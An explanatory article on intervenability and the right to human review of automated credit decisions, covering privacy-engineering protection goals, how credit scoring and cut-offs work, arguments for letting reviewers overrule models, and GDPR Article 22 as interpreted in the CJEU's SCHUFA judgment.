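# Intervenability: the right to human review of automated credit decisions

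## What is intervenability, and how is a credit decision automated?

A system has intervenability if the people it affects and the people responsible for it can intervene effectively in its processing. The term comes from privacy engineering, which turns data protection rules into features of software and of the organisations that run it. In consumer lending, intervenability means that when a bank's system refuses a loan, sets a credit limit or fixes an interest rate, the applicant can have the result reviewed by an employee who is able to understand and overrule it.

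Lenders that handle many small loans commonly leave the first decision to software. A statistical model estimates how likely an applicant is to fail to repay and expresses the estimate as a credit score. Fixed rules then turn the score into an approval or a refusal, often within seconds. Such a system can work well for most applicants but produce a wrong decision about one, for instance because a record about her is out of date.

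### Intervenability as a protection goal

*Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, Jensen and Rost, 2015) defines intervenability as the possibility of intervening in any ongoing or planned data processing that bears on privacy. It is one of the paper's six protection goals, which are properties that engineers can design for and that lawyers and authorities can check. Three of the goals come from classical IT security. Confidentiality means that unauthorised parties cannot access data or services, integrity means that nobody can modify them without authorisation or without detection, and availability means that access is always possible in a comprehensible and timely form. The other three goals, intervenability, unlinkability and transparency, are specific to privacy. Unlinkability prevents anyone from joining up data across areas of life with different purposes, as when a shop's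 loyalty-card data turns up in a loan file. Transparency means that people can understand and reconstruct the processing at any time, including its legal and organisational setting.

The six goals form three opposed pairs, and intervenability is paired with integrity. Under complete integrity, nobody changes the data or the process and the organisation that runs the system defines both, while under complete intervenability everything can be changed and the individual defines it. A lender needs some of each, because scores would soon be worthless if any clerk could raise them, and every error would be final if nobody could change a result. The definitions allow a compromise, because integrity rules out only unauthorised or undetected changes. An employee with the authority to overrule a refusal violates neither goal if the system logs the change. Hansen (2015), in *The Art of Intervenability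 for Privacy Engineering*, related this kind of manual override to hospitals' break-glass procedures, which give staff privileged access in an emergency and log it.

Meis and Heisel, in *Understanding the Privacy Goal Intervenability*, quote Hansen's fuller definition, which gives the purpose of intervening as "corrective measures and counterbalances where necessary". They treat transparency as a prerequisite, because people must know what a system does with their data and what options they have before they can use those options. Hansen was less strict, writing that a lack of transparency can itself be a reason to intervene, as long as people know they may. An applicant refused credit without an explanation faces this lack of transparency.

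The idea of intervenability predates the term. Hansen traced it to 1983, when the German Federal Constitutional Court derived from the constitution a right to informational self-determination, under which individuals decide in principle how their personal data are disclosed and used. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive then gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal traits, including creditworthiness. France had insisted on the rule, which followed earlier French law. Exceptions required safeguards, such as letting the person give her point of view.

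Engineers nevertheless paid the goal little attention. According to Hansen, this is because intervenability is hard to formalise and measure, and software alone often cannot provide it. It also needs a running system with users and clear responsibilities, so a research prototype is of limited use.

### The Standard Data Protection Model

Germany's data protection authorities made this goal more practical with their Standard Data Protection Model. BfDI's *The standard data protection model*, a page of the federal data protection commissioner, describes the model as a procedure for translating the requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general data protection law, into concrete technical and organisational measures. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. The DSK, the conference of the German federal and state authorities, authorised a first version of the model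 for publication in November 2016. Version 3.0a, DSK's *The Standard Data Protection Model* (2022), followed on 24 November 2022.

The model has seven goals: the six already described, and data minimisation. In this model, intervenability means that people must get their GDPR rights promptly and effectively, provided that the legal conditions are met. The organisation that controls the processing must also be able to intervene in it at any time, from the collection of the data to their erasure. This definition is stricter than the 2015 one because the mere possibility of intervening is no longer enough, but it is also narrower because a person can claim only what a statute already grants.

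The GDPR provisions that fall under the goal include the rights to rectification (Article 16), erasure (Article 17), restriction of processing (Article 18) and data portability (Article 20), the right to intervention in automated decisions (Article 22(3)), and the duty to carry out orders of a supervisory authority (Article 58). The authorities list typical measures for most of these. For rectification and restriction, staff need database fields in which they can block an entry or add a counterstatement, and a way to find and consistently correct everything the organisation stores about one person. The second measure matters to a bank, which may hold the same information in the application file, the customer database and the log of the scoring system. The authorities also recommend a single point of contact to help people exercise their rights. For orders from an authority, operators should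 be able to switch off one function without harming the rest, so that a bank could, for example, halt automatic refusals and still pay out approved loans.

The model covers automated decisions in less detail. It includes a requirement, derived from Article 22(3), that someone must be able to intervene manually in the automated process and correct the decision in an individual case. But the authorities assigned none of the typical measures for intervenability to that article. The requirements that Meis and Heisel derived from a draft of the GDPR and an international privacy standard have a similar gap. Their seven interventions for individuals include withdrawing consent, objecting to the processing and challenging the accuracy of data. All seven affect the data or the permission to use them. None lets an individual reopen a decision already made using the data, which is what a refused applicant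 usually wants.

The statutes that do address the decision require intervenability under other names. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives data subjects "the right to obtain human intervention" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026, also provides for human intervention, including a right to request a review. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning that assigned people can monitor, interpret, disregard or stop them.

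### From application to notice

In a hypothetical case, a bank's system refuses any application that scores below a cut-off of 600. An applicant scores 584, but her records wrongly list a settled debt as open, which lowers her score by 35 points. With a correct record she would score 619 and pass.

She begins her application by entering her income, job, housing costs and existing debts in an online form, along with the amount and term of the loan. If she already has an account with the bank, the system may add data from that account.

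It then queries a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records and sells reports or scores to lenders. The bureau matches her name, date of birth and address to a file and returns a report on her loans, missed payments and defaults. The mistake enters at this step, either because her former creditor didn't report that she paid or because the bureau didn't update the file. The bank can't easily notice it, since an outdated entry looks like any other.

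Next the model turns the data into a score. Developers fit such a model to past borrowers whose outcome the lender already knows. A common method is logistic regression, which expresses the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics. Lenders then rescale the result into handier numbers:

score = A + B × ln(odds of repayment)

The odds are the estimated probability of repayment divided by the probability of default, and A and B are constants that fix the scale. If every 20 points doubles the odds, B is 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9. One false entry that lowers the score by 35 points then cuts the estimated odds by a factor of about 3.4. Some newer models combine many decision trees and do not reduce to a simple sum, but lenders can put their output on the same kind of scale.

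The cut-off turns this sliding scale into a yes or a no. In the simplest calculation, a lender earns G if the borrower repays and loses L if she defaults. With a default probability p, the expected gain is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when p is below G / (G + L). If a good loan earns €500 and a bad one loses €4,500, the limit is 10%, and the lender sets its cut-off at the score that corresponds to this risk. The cut-off is a commercial choice. Because the estimated risk hardly differs between scores of 599 and 601, some lenders refer scores near the cut-off to an employee and automatically refuse only the lower ones.

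The system also applies policy rules, regardless of the score. For example, a lender may reject anyone in insolvency proceedings or anyone whose instalments would exceed a set share of income. Some lenders run these rules first to save the cost of a bureau report. A reviewer has to know whether a rule or the cut-off caused a refusal, because an applicant with 700 points who fails an affordability rule would still be refused with a higher score. In the invented case, the cut-off alone caused the refusal.

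For applicants who pass, the system sets a credit limit and a price, often by score band. Errors at this stage are easy to miss. If the same 35-point mistake lowered an applicant's score from 650 to 615, she would still get her loan, perhaps at a higher interest rate, and would have little reason to suspect an error or ask for a review.

The notice comes last, by letter, e-mail or on the screen. It is often the first thing the applicant learns about the process, and by then her former creditor, the bureau and the bank have all contributed to the result. Hansen named better or worse credit conditions as one possible consequence when companies enrich personal data step by step, and she pointed out that a different party may be responsible at each step. The refusal at 584 is an example. It is wrong even though the model worked as its developers intended and the cut-off is where the bank wants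 it.

### Six levels of intervention

An employee could respond to the 584 in several ways. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require, especially planning. He has one series of levels for continuous processes, such as a car parking itself, and another for decisions on separate cases, which include loans. His examples of separate cases come mainly from warehouses and purchasing. The right-hand column of the table applies his levels to the invented loan, where the reviewer is the employee who re-examines the result.

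| Level | What the person does | The invented loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the output and lets the system resume when new information arrives or a deadline passes | The reviewer sets the refusal aside and holds the application until the bureau has checked the debt |
| 2 | Rejects or modifies the decision in the current case | The reviewer approves the loan although the score stays at 584 |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case | The reviewer marks the debt as settled, and the system recalculates the score as 619 and approves |
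| 4 | Changes parameters or rules to explore the effect on the current case | The reviewer runs the score with and without the debt to see whether it explains the refusal |
| 5 | Changes parameters or rules for certain types of future case | For a month, the bank refers every applicant with an open entry from the same creditor to an employee |
| 6 | Influences several interdependent cases, with an eye to side effects | The reviewer also looks at the applicant's credit card limit, which depends on the same entry and on the new loan |

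Levels 2 and 3 both end in an approval here, but only level 3 corrects the false entry. An approval at level 2 is an override, a person's decision to depart from the system's output. The applicant gets her loan, but her next application may fail because of the same entry. If the interest rate depends on the score, she may also pay the rate for 584 points. At level 3, the input is corrected and the model decides again, which helps only when the input is the problem. If the record had been correct and the applicant had just started a better-paid job that the model cannot take into account, no correction of the data would have raised her score above 600, and only a decision at level 2 would have helped. A reviewer who does not yet know which situation applies can find out at level 4. A higher level involves more effort but is not necessarily a better review.

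Herrmann defines an intervention as limited to a case or a stretch of time, unlike an emergency stop or a permanent reconfiguration. His example is the brake assistant in trucks. Some drivers switch it off near motorway entrances, where merging cars trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a set time and then reactivate it automatically. Lowering the cut-off to 580 for one applicant would work the same way, because the next applicant would again face 600. If reviewers keep making the same correction, Herrmann advises changing the system, so the organisation has to keep a record of interventions.

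Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test them in a study of his own. He also found only isolated intervention features in existing products, such as the party mode of a heating system, and no complete interface designed for intervention. His taxonomy is useful for describing what a bank might let its reviewers do, but it does not address whether reviewers who can work at level 3 or 4 make better credit decisions than those confined to level 2.

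### Who can intervene

Herrmann writes mainly about people who use a system, often at work. A loan applicant is not a user in this sense, since she cannot open the file or change a threshold. Hansen's list of those who may intervene is wider: the person whose data the system processes, the organisation in control, and the supervisory authority. In a bank, it helps to distinguish the applicant's power to start a review, the reviewer's power to change a result, and the institution's power to stop a model. Hansen and colleagues list techniques that fit these powers, with help desks for the first, manual override of automated decisions for the second, and a stop button for processes for the third.

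A bank can have any one of these without the others. One bank may run a complaints line whose staff can only repeat the refusal, so the applicant gets a token review, which confirms the system's output without any real examination. Another may let experienced employees overrule the system but show them only applications within ten points of the cut-off. The invented applicant scored 584, which is 16 points short, so nobody there will look at her file unless she has a way to ask.

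The power to stop a model matters when a fault affects many people at once. Suppose the bureau had failed to process a batch of settled debts. Individual reviews would help the applicants who complained, but the system would keep refusing the others until the bank stopped it. Someone would still have to reopen the refusals already sent. If the bank does not stop the system itself, a supervisory authority may order it to. The requirements that Meis and Heisel took from the draft GDPR include the power of these authorities to ban processing, temporarily or permanently.

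Organisations can have reasons to withhold such powers. Hansen described homes with sensors and cameras that alert a monitoring service when a resident falls. Nobody could deactivate the devices, because an off switch would have shifted liability. Liability raises the same problem when a reviewer can approve a loan that the system refused. A reviewer who expects to answer for the loss if the borrower defaults has a reason to leave the refusal in place.

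## Why should a person be able to overrule a credit model?

A lender could settle the question of a reviewer's liability by not letting anyone change the system's results. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined several justifications for a general right to a human decision and accepted none. He wrote about public authorities using such systems for bail and welfare decisions, but much of his reasoning also applies to loans. The arguments for letting a reviewer overrule the model are that records contain errors, that a score describes a group and not a person, that applicants deserve a hearing, and that someone must answer for the result.

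### Errors in the record

A sound model still produces a wrong score from wrong data. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives examples: an applicant has changed jobs, her credit history contains redundant entries, or a public record belongs to another person with the same name. She often cannot see the mistake because she typically knows only the data she entered herself.

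A lender has little reason to reject a proven correction. By using a model, it accepts the model's output on correct data. If an applicant proves that her stored data are wrong, and the model would approve her on the correct data, the lender should approve her by its own standard. To refuse her, it would have to question its own model. The applicant with 584 points is in this position if she has a receipt for the settled debt.

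Huq treats accuracy as a property of the whole system. He notes that the US Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct result, even in criminal cases, and asks only that a procedure keep the overall risk of error acceptable. By this measure, he argues, software will often do better than people at tasks both can perform. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which replacing judges with a machine could have halved the rate of reoffending among those released, from 20% to 10%. He also mentions Flint, Michigan, which gave up an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 under pressure from the community. The city went back to human judgement and found far fewer defective pipes.

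In these comparisons, a person and a machine each decide every case. A reviewer re-examines only some of the machine's results, and accuracy on average doesn't help someone whose file is wrong. A model can be well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the people with an estimated risk of 10% do default, even when some of their records are wrong. This is because its developers fitted it to records with similar mistakes, which even out across the group but not for each person. Huq himself recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only when someone investigated.

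Under EU law, the accuracy of each person's record matters. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) contrasts the GDPR's rights of correction with the view of some big data advocates that a large enough dataset makes up for inaccurate entries.

The strength of this argument depends on the share of refusals that correct data would reverse. Freiesleben and colleagues describe how errors arise, but not how often. A general error rate for credit reports would not settle the matter either, because it would include errors that do not affect decisions, such as an old telephone number. Even if correct data would reverse a large share of refusals, that would mainly justify a right to correct the data and have the system recalculate the score. A person is needed when the evidence conflicts, for example when the applicant has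 a receipt but her former creditor insists that the debt is unpaid.

### One applicant among a thousand

Suppose all the data are correct and 1,000 applicants each have an estimated default risk of 10%. If the model is well calibrated, about 900 of them would repay. With the earlier figures of €500 earned on each good loan and €4,500 lost on each bad one, lending to all of them would earn about €450,000 and lose about the same amount. The bank has no financial reason to lend, so it refuses all 1,000, including the 900 or so who would have repaid.

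Freiesleben and colleagues call these 900 refusals "normatively incorrect", because the bank aims to lend to people who will repay. They also call them "epistemically correct", because the refusals follow from the available data and the level of risk the bank has chosen to accept. Nobody can tell at the time of the decision which applicants are among the 900.

A reviewer who has only the model's data cannot tell which applicants will default either. If she approved 500 of the 1,000 applicants on instinct, she should expect about 50 defaults, which is still 10%. She can improve on the score only with facts that the model did not use. Suppose that 400 of the applicants have just signed a permanent employment contract, and that this lowers their risk to 4%. The risk of the other 600 must then be 14%, since the average is still 10%.

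| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Bank's result if it lends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with a new permanent contract | 384 | 16 | €120,000 gain |
| 600 without one | 516 | 84 | €120,000 loss |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 100 | €0 |

A reviewer who checks the contracts would approve the 400 and refuse the 600. The bank earns €120,000, and 384 people get a loan they will repay. Another 516 who would have repaid are refused. Checking the contracts makes the groups smaller and the estimates better, but the reviewer still judges each applicant as a member of a group.

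Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence" and cite the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also present a theorem that decisions based on more evidence misjudge no more people on average. The theorem needs a qualification for lending, because a default in this example costs the bank nine times what a good loan earns. If 1,000 approved applicants have a 9% risk of default, and a new fact splits them into 500 with a risk of 6% and 500 with a risk of 12%, the bank would now refuse the second 500, although 440 of them would have repaid. Its profit would double from €50,000 to €100,000, but the number of people it misjudged would rise from 90 to 470. Reviewing decisions at the applicant's request largely avoids this problem, because people who got their loan seldom ask for a review.

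In practice, the reviewer does not have the 4% either. No lender has a model that covers every fact an applicant might bring, so the applicant must argue that her fact lowers her risk enough, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. An applicant will also mention a new contract but not that she expects to lose her job, so the reviewer has to ask questions as well as read what she submits.

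Huq doubts that people judge individuals while machines judge groups. Developers can feed individual facts into a model, and an employee may rely on generalisations. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she walked past and the screen looked blue. If they are wrong, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Huq accepts that this difference can matter when an authority assigns responsibility for a past act, but he sees no obvious objection to using statistical evidence for a prediction.

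A loan refusal is based on a prediction, so an applicant cannot object merely because the bank drew on other borrowers' behaviour. But the entry "debt still open" is a statement about the past, and the bank should support it with something closer to direct evidence about that debt than to an inference from other people's behaviour.

A score can also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the applicant. Developers could usually have built other models that predict equally well, for instance by using a different random starting point, and these models may disagree about her. Suppose that seven out of ten equally good models refuse her and three approve. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least three of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues regard such disagreement as a ground for contesting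 the decision. It gives a reviewer a reason to look for further facts, although it does not show which answer is right.

Letting reviewers consider new facts can bring back the inconsistency that lenders hoped a model would remove. One reviewer may accept a job offer as evidence while another does not, or a reviewer may trust an applicant who resembles her. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens. A bank can limit the problem by requiring reviewers to name the new fact behind every override, then checking whether the same fact led to the same result for different applicants. Removing human review would not guarantee equal treatment, since a model can reproduce past discrimination present in its data. Huq replies that human errors can be just as unequally distributed, and more frequent.

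### Dignity and a voice

The right to a human decision predates modern credit models and did not depend on their error rates. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces it to a French data protection act of January 1978. Section 2 of the act barred courts from basing an assessment of human conduct on automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality. Other public and private decision-makers could use such processing, but not as their only basis. Section 3 gave people a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind results used against them. Portugal and Spain passed comparable rules in 1991 and 1992.

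The European Commission gave two reasons for including such a right in what became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In 1990, it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions would make decisions based only on a person's "data shadow", leaving her no way to influence the result. In 1992, it added that a computer's output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This is an early description of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It also shows a weakness in human review, because an employee who always follows the score gives the applicant no more influence than the software does.

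In 1992, the Commission considered that a bank could approve loans on a score alone, but that after a negative score it had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying the final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The draft was then worded to cover only adverse decisions. The final Article 15 dropped this wording but allowed automated decisions on contracts if the person got what she had asked for or had suitable safeguards. Bygrave criticised the assumption that a granted request is harmless. A bank's software might offer someone a loan on terms that look good to her, although a fuller picture of her circumstances would have justified a larger loan or easier repayments.

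Bygrave saw a link between this right and human dignity, and suggested that being judged by a machine could, in some circumstances, be a significant harm in itself. He was less confident about the right's practical effect and compared it to a house of cards, because it failed if any one of several conditions was missing. Someone who used it successfully could demand a critical review of the criteria behind the decision, but not a change to them. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* says that Article 22 of the GDPR, which replaced the earlier right, offers stronger protection on its face, but the chapter also raises doubts about Article 22.

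Huq argues that dignity is too vague to support a right unless a fuller theory gives it content. He cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. He also questions whether people have an interest in taking part for its own sake, since most criminal defendants exercise their right to be heard by choosing a lawyer to speak for them. This is a fair objection to a review that only lets an applicant feel heard, but it is weaker against one in which she can explain a missed payment and the reviewer can act on the explanation. Bygrave read the directive's safeguard in this practical way, as requiring those responsible for the decision to take the person's view into account before the decision became final.

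A right that depends on a request favours people who know about it and argue well. Huq would rather pursue benefits to the whole system by means that do not depend on which individuals happen to use a right. Levesque (2024) calls elites' exemption from automated treatment "analog privilege", and one example is human review for a select few in content moderation. A bank can reduce the imbalance by offering a simple request form, or by applying a correction to everyone with the same faulty entry. The Commission's 1992 suggestion to study every negative case went further, because it did not depend on who complains.

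It would also cost more and delay every refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that answering all the additional evidence could be expensive and burdensome. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, checking every contract earns the bank €120,000, so the reviews are profitable only if each costs less than €120. This calculation leaves out the value of the loans to the 384 people who get them. A bank that considers only its own profit will therefore review fewer cases than would be worthwhile for both sides. Approvals can stay instant, so only people who would otherwise be refused quickly have to wait.

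### Public attitudes

Many people seem to prefer human judgement in lending, though not in every field. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four scenarios and asked how acceptable human and automated decisions would be. In the mortgage scenario, a company set a high or low interest rate based on the risk of default.

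| Scenario | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario except medical insurance. Participants who favoured human decisions on mortgages mentioned young adults, immigrants and gig workers, who may lack a long credit history, and people whose circumstances had improved since an earlier problem. Others worried that employees would be prejudiced, in a bad mood or under pressure to meet quotas, and some valued software because it has no emotions. In the mortgage scenario, 75% of those who had to choose between accuracy and equal treatment of groups preferred the more accurate options, even though these involved moderate or strong bias.

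The survey is only indirect evidence that people support a right to review. Participants judged invented cases and rated human and automated decisions separately. They did not rate a process in which software decides first and a person can overrule it. But the two mortgage percentages add up to 118.7%, so at least 18.7% of participants found both kinds of decision acceptable.

### Someone who answers for the result

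A refused applicant needs someone who can give reasons for the result and change it if the reasons are bad. Huq argues that automated decisions do not lack human reasons. Developers choose the training data, the characteristics the model uses and how to test it, so people have made the relevant judgements before the system processes an application. In a bank, these people can defend a cut-off score of 600, but they have never seen the applicant's file and cannot say whether her debt is settled. Some of Bosri and colleagues' participants feared that a system would use wrong information and nobody would notice.

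An employee can fill the gap only if she has the power to change the result. If the bank merely has her sign refusals, she takes the blame for decisions she did not make. The bank also has to judge her by whether her decision was reasonable on the facts she had, so that she doesn't decide out of fear of liability. Even reasonable approvals can end in default, as they would for 16 of the 400 applicants with a new contract.

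Huq would rather give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which directs attention to the quality of the system. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, note that US proposals also focused on rules for whole systems, mostly applied in advance. They argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, including loan decisions. They model this right on due process, the American legal tradition of fair procedure for people whose interests are at stake.

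The two approaches catch different faults. A bank can see from its statistics that a model underestimates a whole group of borrowers, which a single applicant could hardly prove. But the applicant may be the only one who knows that a particular entry is wrong, such as a settled debt reported as open. Her challenge can also reveal a wider fault if the bank checks whether the same creditor has misreported other settled debts.

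The effect of a right to contest depends on its design. Kaminski and Urban distinguish four types along two axes, from precise rules to open standards and from procedural to substantive rights. A precise procedural rule might give a refused applicant 30 days to object and the bank 14 days to reply. The bank could meet its deadline and still confirm every refusal. A substantive standard might require the bank to reverse any refusal that the correct facts do not support, which protects the applicant better but leaves more room for dispute about what the facts support. Either type requires the lender to spend time and disclose information. Freiesleben and colleagues question whether a lender that cannot give applicants enough support to contest a decision should automate it at all.

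## When does a credit score count as an automated decision under EU data protection law?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Paragraph 2 contains three exceptions, and paragraph 3 adds safeguards, including the right to human intervention. It was long unclear whether these rules cover credit scores, because a score is only a number and often comes from a credit bureau, which neither grants nor refuses loans. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held on 7 December 2023 that a bureau's score can itself be an automated decision. The case is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German bureau involved.

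### Decision, automation and effect

Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision". According to recital 71, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, the term may include a "measure", and one example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22(1) does not limit the term to unfavourable results, so an automatic approval can count too.

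A decision rests solely on automated processing if no person has real influence on the result, for example when an employee merely forwards the system's refusal. Credit scoring is a typical case of profiling, a form of automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate traits such as someone's economic situation or reliability.

A legal effect changes a person's rights or duties, such as when a bank terminates an overdraft agreement. Refusing a loan seldom does this, because applicants generally have no legal claim to credit. But a refusal can still affect them as much as a legal change would, and the wording "similarly significantly" covers such refusals.

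The CJEU also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, although the article is worded as a "right". The prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it, so a bank needs an exception before it refuses anyone automatically. If applicants had to invoke it, a bank could refuse people automatically until one of them objected.

### The exceptions and their safeguards

The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 22(3) applies only to the contract and consent exceptions, and requires the organisation in control of the processing to give the person at least human intervention, a chance to express her point of view and a way to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain "suitable measures", which Article 22 does not list.

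| Exception | Example in lending | Where the safeguards come from |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A lender decides on an online loan application | Article 22(3) |
| Authorising law | A statute permits automated fraud checks | The authorising statute |
| Explicit consent | An applicant separately agrees to an automated decision | Article 22(3) |

The Court used recital 71 to fill this gap. An authorising law must also give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. It must require the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccuracies, keep the risk of error low, secure the data and prevent discrimination. A national law that permits automated scoring without these protections doesn't create a valid exception.

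Whichever exception a lender uses, Article 22(4) restricts decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The lender must have suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent to the use of those data or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The right to human intervention under Article 22(3) applies only if the decision was automated. If an employee really decided on the application, that article gives the applicant no right to a second opinion. A bank can therefore avoid the duty to offer a review by genuinely involving a person in the original decision. The Consumer Credit Directive contains a separate right to a review, with its own conditions.

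### The SCHUFA case

A lender refused a loan to a woman referred to as OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong.

SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores. It refused to disclose which data it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

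OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse on 18 October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint on 3 June 2020, and OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. On 1 October 2021 that court referred the case to the CJEU, asking whether the automated calculation of a score is itself a decision under Article 22(1) if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU answered the question despite SCHUFA's objection that it no longer mattered because SCHUFA had given OQ enough information and had already erased the score.

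The Court found the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Automation was not in dispute, because SCHUFA's activity was profiling and the question referred to the Court described an automated calculation. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. Relying on that finding, the Court concluded that a score with such a determining role affects the applicant at least significantly.

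Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how lenders use it. Verfassungsblog (2023), in a commentary published a week after the judgment, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The same score from the same formula may be a decision when a bureau sends it to a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not when it goes to a bank that treats it as a minor factor. A bureau can't tell from its own model whether Article 22 applies without knowing how its customers use the score.

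The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a refusal rate alone can overstate how much a lender relies on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with a low bureau score. If 90 of the 100 also fail the bank's own affordability rule, the bank would have refused them whatever their score. The bank refuses five of the ten who pass the rule and lends to the other five. Whether that is strong reliance is debatable, and the judgment gives no method for separating the score's influence from that of other factors.

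### The gap between bureau and bank

The Court also considered the consequences of treating only the lender's refusal as a decision. The score would then count as preparation, and the bureau would not have to follow the rules on exceptions and safeguards, even though its calculation largely determined the result.

If the bureau made no decision, the applicant would also have trouble obtaining an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, a phrase the CJEU later interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. She could not demand this information from the bureau, and although she could ask the bank, it generally would not have it. To close this gap, the Court treated the bureau's calculation as a decision in itself.

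If the bank's software refuses the application without any real human influence, that refusal is also an automated decision, and recital 71 gives this as an example. One loan application can therefore involve two automated decisions by two organisations, and each organisation needs an exception and must provide safeguards.

The invented applicant with 584 points may need human review at both the bank and the credit bureau. If her bank bought the score from the bureau instead of calculating its own, the bank's reviewer might not see the debt that lowered it and could not recalculate the score without that debt, but could still approve the loan. An employee at the bureau could mark the debt as settled and raise the score to 619, but could not grant the loan. The bureau's correction would also reach every other lender that buys her score.

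It is less clear which exception a bureau can use. A bureau usually has no contract with the person it scores and has not asked for her explicit consent. The contract exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how it processes data. A bureau could argue that this includes the bank's loan contract, and that the bank needs a score for that contract. The opposing argument is that many lenders can calculate their own scores, so the bureau's score is convenient but not necessary. The Court did not decide this, because the Wiesbaden court had asked only about the exception for decisions authorised by law.

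### German law after the judgment

The law in question, Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, permits businesses to use scores for decisions about contracts if the data are demonstrably relevant, the statistical method is scientifically recognised and the score isn't based only on addresses. It also restricts which unpaid debts a bureau may include in a score. If there is no court judgment and the debtor has not acknowledged the debt, the creditor must normally have sent at least two written reminders, and the debtor must not have contested the claim.

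The Wiesbaden court doubted that Section 31 was enough, because it regulates the use of a score but not its calculation. The CJEU left the final assessment to the German judges but said that if Section 31 does not qualify, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and would automatically be in breach of Article 22(1). Section 31, as quoted in the judgment, also gives no right to human intervention or to contest a score. Since the Court requires an authorising law to contain both rights, this is a further reason to doubt that Section 31 qualifies.

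A national law that authorises scoring under Article 22(2)(b), including any German one, must also respect the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy, and its rules on when processing is lawful. One of those rules permits processing for a company's legitimate interests unless the person's interests outweigh them. The Court held that a member state may not decide the result of this balancing in advance for every case.

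In February 2024 the German government proposed to replace Section 31 with a new Section 37a, which would have covered the creation of scores as well as their use and barred certain kinds of data from scoring. The bill lapsed when Parliament did not pass it before the early election of February 2025. Meanwhile, applicants went to the civil courts. In March 2025 the Regional Court of Bamberg, ruling at first instance, found that SCHUFA's scoring breached Article 22 and awarded a claimant €1,000 in damages.

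### Five outputs

The table applies the conditions of Article 22(1) to five common outputs of lenders' systems. Recital 71 directly supports the answer for the instant refusal. The other answers come from applying the general conditions, and a court could disagree with them.

| Output | Does Article 22(1) apply? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Instant refusal | Yes | No person had any influence |
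| Referral to staff | Usually not | Whether the employee really decides |
| Lower limit | Often | The size and purpose of the reduction |
| Higher price | Often | The extra cost to the borrower |
| Fraud block | Yes, if it ends or seriously delays the application | The duration and consequences of the block |

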